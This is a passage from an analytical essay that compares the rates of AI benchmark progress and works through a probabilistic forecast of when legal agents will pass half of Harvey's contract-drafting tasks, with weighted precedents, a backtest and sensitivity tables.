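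Comparing scores across a row is risky because 40% means something different in each column. On SWE-bench Verified, it is the share of problems where the code passes every test. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, it is the share of tasks where the AI at least equals a professional, and on APEX-Agents, the share where it meets every criterion. A human programmer would not necessarily score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, and a professional compared with an equally good one would not score 100% on GDPval.

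The speed of improvement is a little easier to compare than the level. Percentages move slowly near 0 and 100, so it helps to use the odds of success (successes divided by failures). A score of 33% gives odds of about 0.5, and a score of 81% gives about 4.2.

| Test | Period | Rise in the best score | Growth in the odds | Time for the odds to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 to December 2025 | 33% to 81% | 9-fold | 5 months |
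| GDPval | Mid-2024 to February 2026 | 13.7% to 74% | 18-fold | 5 months |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 27-fold | Under 3 months |

By this measure, AI's scores on both broad tests improved at least as fast as its scores on software. But small changes in the assumptions shift these figures. If unfair tests made about 16% of SWE-bench Verified impossible to solve honestly, AI's odds of solving the remaining problems doubled every three months. If we use the second-best agent for November, the Remote Labor Index's doubling time rises to almost four months, and some of that slower improvement still came from better scaffolds and bigger budgets. Doubling times also depend on the mix of tasks, since the same improvement in AI looks slower on a test with a wider range of difficulty.

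The estimates are too rough to rank the three tests by how quickly AI improved on them, but they suggest that AI is improving noticeably outside software as well. Mertens and colleagues also found broad progress when they analyzed workers' ratings of thousands of written tasks. AI had improved steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few.

### Whether the order fits verifiability

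On this evidence, AI progress on self-contained work that ends in a document has been similar to its progress in software, with a lag of up to a year. AI performance on multimedia freelance work started far behind but has recently risen at least as fast. Law, finance, accounting and medicine have too few comparable scores to judge.

The verifiability account predicts that software should lead and design should trail, since no computer can reliably predict whether a client will like a logo. Progress has broadly followed that order. In GDPval, software development was also among the occupations where models did best, and both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat the human programmers.

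The details fit less well. Transformer lists editors and government grant managers alongside programmers among the occupations where Claude matched or beat people, but nobody has an automatic test for good editing. In the freelance projects, agents did well on logos and sound effects, while Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming jobs still often went wrong. The successful tasks seem to have had briefs that contained everything the AI needed, and to have produced a single piece of work that did not have to be consistent with many other files. The logos and sound effects were also made with the help of image and sound generators, which developers trained differently from coding agents.

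The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is the hardest result for a strict version of the theory to explain. Even an AI judge built to grade the index's projects was wrong by a factor of two or three, so developers can't have had accurate automatic rewards for most of them. Rough checks may be enough, since a critic agent can detect a missing file or a crooked wall without good aesthetic judgment. Skills may also carry over from programming. The July agents worked in Claude Code and Codex, and an agent that writes code well can write a program that draws a 3D model or edits a video.

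If skills from coding carry over to law, AI could improve at legal work faster than the field's lack of tests suggests, particularly at drafting and document review, where an agent can work through files as it would through code. Those skills would help less when a client has not yet explained what she wants.

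## A forecast for one field, worked through

This forecast is for agents that draft and review contracts. Contract work is a fair test of the argument from software. Contracts are text that an agent can search and edit, and AI companies want to sell to the people who write them, but no computer can run a contract to see whether it works. The forecast rests on several guesses, each marked "assumed" so that a reader who disagrees can change the number and redo the arithmetic.

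### The question and its resolution

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has built a test called the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which an agent gets a client's files and must produce finished legal work. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 tasks on contracts. In one, the other side has returned a services agreement with new demands, including a right to leave after one month of poor service and a move to Delaware law. The agent also has earlier drafts, emails that record past concessions, and a playbook of the terms its company allows. It should accept what both sides have settled, negotiate where it has authority, refuse the one-month exit, and refer the choice of law to a person. The agent fails the whole task if it misses one required edit or warning.

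The forecast is for the date when an independent tester first reports that an agent has passed at least half of these contract tasks. The agent gets one attempt per task and no human help, and a serious factual error counts as a failure. If nobody has published a contract score by the end of 2027, the forecast will instead be judged by the score on Harvey's private test set, which covers 24 areas of law. A fallback is useful because OpenAI and METR both changed the measures that earlier forecasts depended on.

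Lawyers make mistakes too, so half may be a higher bar than it sounds. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports a study in which experienced lawyers produced reliable contract drafts in 56.7% of tasks. In one task, a lawyer typed a 9% penalty where the instructions required 10%, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). Those tasks took people about 13 minutes each, so the comparison with LAB is loose.

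A forecast with a higher bar could also run into faults in the test, as the SWE-bench forecasts did. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) notes that Harvey had to remove 17 criteria from its 120 private tasks because no agent could meet them. An agent can't pass a task that has even one impossible criterion, so up to 14% of the tasks may have been impossible to pass before then.

The starting score is an assumption because Grupen and colleagues published no results for the contract tasks. On the private test set, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives GPT-6.2 Astra 15.0% and Claude Fable 5.2 7.2%. OpenAI's claim that its model passed more than twice as often is based on these figures. Vals AI measured 16.3% for Astra in a different scaffold. The top score in Vals AI's test was 27.1%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but Vals AI does not fail a task for invented facts that its criteria miss.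 This difference in scoring matters because a model can meet many criteria and still make serious errors. Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in Artificial Analysis' top 15, but it made 1.68 serious factual errors per task and passed only 8.9% of the tasks.

The assumed starting score is therefore 15%, as if contract tasks were as hard as the average legal task, though they may be harder. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that in an early study by Vals AI, lawyers still beat the AI tools at marking up contracts. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found only 47.5% of the points that the official commentary raised about clauses in Japanese model contracts, even though it graded its own answers.

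GPT-6.2 Astra already meets 93.8% of the individual criteria. If its misses fell at random, it would have to meet about 97.7% to pass half of the tasks, which means cutting its misses by nearly two-thirds.

### Choosing and weighting the precedents

Forecasters usually pick whichever analogy comes to mind. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a more disciplined procedure. Each expert lists every similar case she can think of, rates how closely each resembles the present one, and matches each past case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator then works out the forecast, so the experts can't adjust it to fit what they already expected.

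One study tested structured analogies on decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not improve accuracy.

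This is decent evidence for writing analogies down and rating them, though the method was wrong more often than right. The 60% may reflect the experts' knowledge as much as the procedure. The results also don't show how well the method predicts timing, because a conflict has only a few possible outcomes, while a date can fall anywhere. They do suggest asking people separately and preferring those who know both fields, such as lawyers who write software.

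Three precedents are available for contract work: software agents, agents that use a computer through its screen, and self-driving cars. In the procedure that Green and Armstrong tested, an administrator takes the outcome of each expert's closest analogy. With only one forecaster, that would discard self-driving cars, the slow precedent, so this forecast departs from their procedure and weights each precedent by its similarity rating. The ratings are assumed and run from 0 (unlike contract work) to 3 (very like it).

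| Feature of contract work | Software agents | Computer use | Self-driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent works on text it can search and edit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No exact automatic check exists | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One missed detail can spoil the result | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Developers of language models are investing in it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The table leaves out the harm that mistakes can do, because it matters little for a test score.

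### A date from each precedent

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The agents need to gain 1.73 in log-odds to go from a score of 15% (−1.73) to 50% (0). The lag formula for time horizons doesn't help here because nobody has a reliable time horizon for legal work.

| Precedent | Evidence | Gain in log-odds per year | Time to gain 1.73 | Date |
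| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software agents | SWE-bench Verified, 33.2% to 80.9% in 16 months | 1.6 | 13 months | December 2027 |
| Computer use | OSWorld, 12.2% to 72.6% in 20 months | 1.8 | 12 months | November 2027 |
| Self-driving | Tesla's time horizon, doubling every 20 months | 0.36 | 58 months | September 2031 |

Tesla has no comparable test scores, so its rate comes from the slope of METR's curve, on which each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success. This assumes that the same slope applies to driving. For a software horizon that doubles every four months, the same conversion gives a gain of 1.8 in log-odds a year, close to the 1.6 measured from test scores.

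Software and computer use give almost the same date. The disagreement that matters is between both of them and self-driving.

### Testing the method on computer use

Would this method have worked before? Suppose that at the end of 2024 a forecaster wanted to predict OSWorld scores from progress in software. The record on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 33.2% in August to 55% in December, or from −0.70 to 0.20 in log-odds. A gain of 0.90 in four months is 2.70 a year. The OSWorld record was 24.5%, or −1.13, and adding 2.70 gives 1.57. Converting back,

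score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.57)) = 83%

The record a year later was 72.6%. The forecast was 10 points too high, while the AI Digest survey's median was 13 points too low.

The method does much worse if the software series ends at the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 that December. The annual rate becomes 4.89 and the OSWorld forecast 98%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's score, which was best-of-five. But the accepted record also rose that December, to 62%, and a series ending there predicts about 90%. Even the original series gives 88% if the rise to 55% took three and a half months rather than four.

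These problems arise because the record covers only four months. Converting it to an annual rate triples any error in the endpoint. A forecaster should use the longest available series in which every score follows the same rules, then vary the endpoint to see how much the result changes.

The outcome is also an endpoint, and it depends on which score is used. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%. *Checking in on AI-2027* describes a high score on a successor set, OSWorld-Verified, by an agent system that made ten attempts at each task.

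Picking the wrong precedent would have made the forecast worse than any of these endpoints did. At Tesla's rate of progress, the forecast OSWorld score would have been only 32%. One backtest can't show how often software is the right precedent, and it may have fit computer use by luck.

### Adjusting for scaffolds

Some of the improvement in law is already available in Astra for Law, a commercial product that combines GPT-6.2 Astra with instructions for legal work and a large index of legal sources. In Artificial Analysis' tests, it passed 20.8% of the tasks, compared with 15.0% for the plain model, a gain of 0.40 in log-odds. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports a smaller gain on Harvey's own version of the tests, from 14.6% to 16.2%, or 0.12 in log-odds.

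The index probably helps most when the agent has to find the law itself. Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* reports that, in OpenAI's own test, the legal set-up raised the previous model's score on legal research questions from 38.7% to 54%. But contract tasks come with most of the documents they need. The assumed gain for contracts is 0.26, midway between the two measurements on LAB, which is like starting at 19% instead of 15%.

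More gains of this kind may be available. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) found that agents scored 1.5 points higher when they checked a draft and then revised it. The best model at the time passed only 7.1% of tasks. A scaffold could make every agent check and revise its drafts. But the agents in the study chose whether to check their work, so part of the difference may be that better agents check more.

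The rates taken from software and computer use also need lowering, because part of the past rise came from scaffolds that gave agents abilities legal agents now start with. The assumed share of the rise due to these scaffolds is a quarter. It could be larger, given how much scaffolds once mattered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but plain scaffolds nearly matched more elaborate ones by early 2026, so better models must account for most of the lasting gain.

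With both adjustments, the forecast is February 2028 based on software, December 2027 based on computer use and December 2030 based on self-driving. If half of the past gains came from scaffolds, the software-based forecast would move to September 2028.

### From three dates to a distribution

It is better to estimate the probability of success by a given date under each precedent, then take the weighted average of those probabilities. Averaging the three dates instead would give late 2028, which none of the precedents supports.

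This requires a spread around each date. The assumed spread gives an 80% chance that the true wait is between half and twice the calculated wait, and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In the backtest, the predicted rate was 1.3 times the actual rate with the proper endpoint and 2.3 times with o3's score, so a factor of two seems about right for a careful forecaster.

By the end of 2028, the software precedent then gives an 85% chance that an agent has passed half of the contract tasks. Computer use gives 88% and self-driving 11%. The combined probability is

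0.45 × 85% + 0.25 × 88% + 0.30 × 11% = 64%

The median is June 2028, and the 80% range runs from July 2027 to early 2032. The range is lopsided because most of the probability falls within about two years, while the self-driving precedent adds a long tail.

These dates are for when AI reaches a test score. If firms then took about three years to trust the drafts, as the evidence from software suggests for self-contained work, the median date for unsupervised use would be mid-2031.

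### How the result moves with the weights

| Software / computer use / self-driving | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 / 25 / 30 (the forecast) | 33% | 64% | 84% | June 2028 |
| 25 / 45 / 30 | 34% | 64% | 85% | May 2028 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 42% | 78% | 94% | February 2028 |
| 25 / 15 / 60 | 19% | 41% | 70% | July 2029 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 44% | 85% | 99% | February 2028 |

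Swapping the weights of software and computer use barely changes the forecast. Doubling the weight on self-driving delays the median by more than a year and cuts the chance of success by the end of 2028 from 64% to 41%. Two people who disagree about contract work should therefore focus on how much it resembles driving.

Law's own record would give an earlier date. The best score among the general models in Artificial Analysis' ranking was 9.4% for those released in September 2026 and 15.0% for those released in November. Extending that rate reaches 50% around the end of May 2027. But annualising two months of data multiplies errors by six, and with 120 tasks, luck can easily move a score by three points.

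Kahneman and Tversky's formula lets a forecaster use such a record without trusting it. With an assumed r of 0.2, it moves the median from June to March 2028, a smaller shift than a modest change in the weights would cause.

Later scores will show which precedent fits. If progress follows software or computer use, the best agent should pass more than 40% of the tasks by November 2027, whereas at the self-driving rate it would pass about 25%. May 2027 would be too early to tell, because the predictions for then are about 30% and 22%, and chance could account for much of the difference.

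### When there is no trend to extend

Former Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil objects to the whole approach in his March 2025 essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do with minimal competence. He thinks it fails for tasks AI can't do at all, and that most of AI's future economic value will come from those tasks.

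As evidence, he cites forecasters who expected future AI to resemble the AI of their day. Besides Frey and Osborne, they include economists who later in the 2010s described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, included neither programming nor mathematics, so anyone extending its trends would have missed the abilities that now matter most.

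Erdil proposes reasoning from what is possible in principle. The human brain shows that a system can do any cognitive task a person can, given enough computation, enough data and a good enough learning algorithm. He estimates that the brain needs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about 10²⁴ in total for what a person learns by age 30. AI developers passed the second figure around 2023 and have enough data for most tasks, so they still need a good enough algorithm.

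He estimates that developers have already used at most about 10³⁰ calculations, and he takes 10⁴⁵ as an upper limit on evolution's search. Finding the algorithm might take any amount of computation between the two, so he spreads the probability evenly over those 15 powers of ten. The computation used should grow a thousandfold by 2030, or three powers of ten, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

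The 20% depends heavily on how Erdil spreads the probability. An upper limit of 10⁴⁰ would raise it to 30%, and nothing in the argument makes each power of ten equally likely. The calculation also gives one number for every kind of mental work, so it can't distinguish drafting contracts from preparing tax returns. To rank tasks, Erdil adds that AI should reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where people lack a highly efficient inborn method, as they do for scientific reasoning but not for sight or movement. By that reasoning, contract drafting should come fairly early, although many contracts are private, which limits the data.

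The objection is weaker for legal agents than it recently seemed. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that 13 of the 28 models it tested in July passed no tasks. A score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so no rate of growth can take it to 50%. But most of the 28 models met a majority of the individual criteria. Because a task passes only if every criterion is met, a zero meant that a model had failed at least one criterion on every task, not that it couldn't do the work. A forecaster could have extrapolated the criteria scores instead. Contract tasks are now at 15%, which is within the range where Erdil himself would trust a trend.

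His argument is still a reason to allow for a sudden jump, like the one on FrontierMath when OpenAI announced o3. If such a jump gets 10% of the weight and has a median wait of six months (both numbers are assumptions), the early end of the 80% range moves from July to May 2027. The median moves from June to April 2028, and the late end hardly changes.

The range widens much more if the target is an agent that negotiates a whole contract with a live opponent. Grupen and colleagues test each stage separately and tell the agent which step comes next, so there are no scores for a whole negotiation to extrapolate from. That leaves Erdil's calculation, which gives roughly a one-in-ten chance by 2030, or somewhat more, but no median. Erdil has also argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away, as Epoch AI notes. A forecaster can defend a range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century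 for this target, but has little basis for choosing a year within it.
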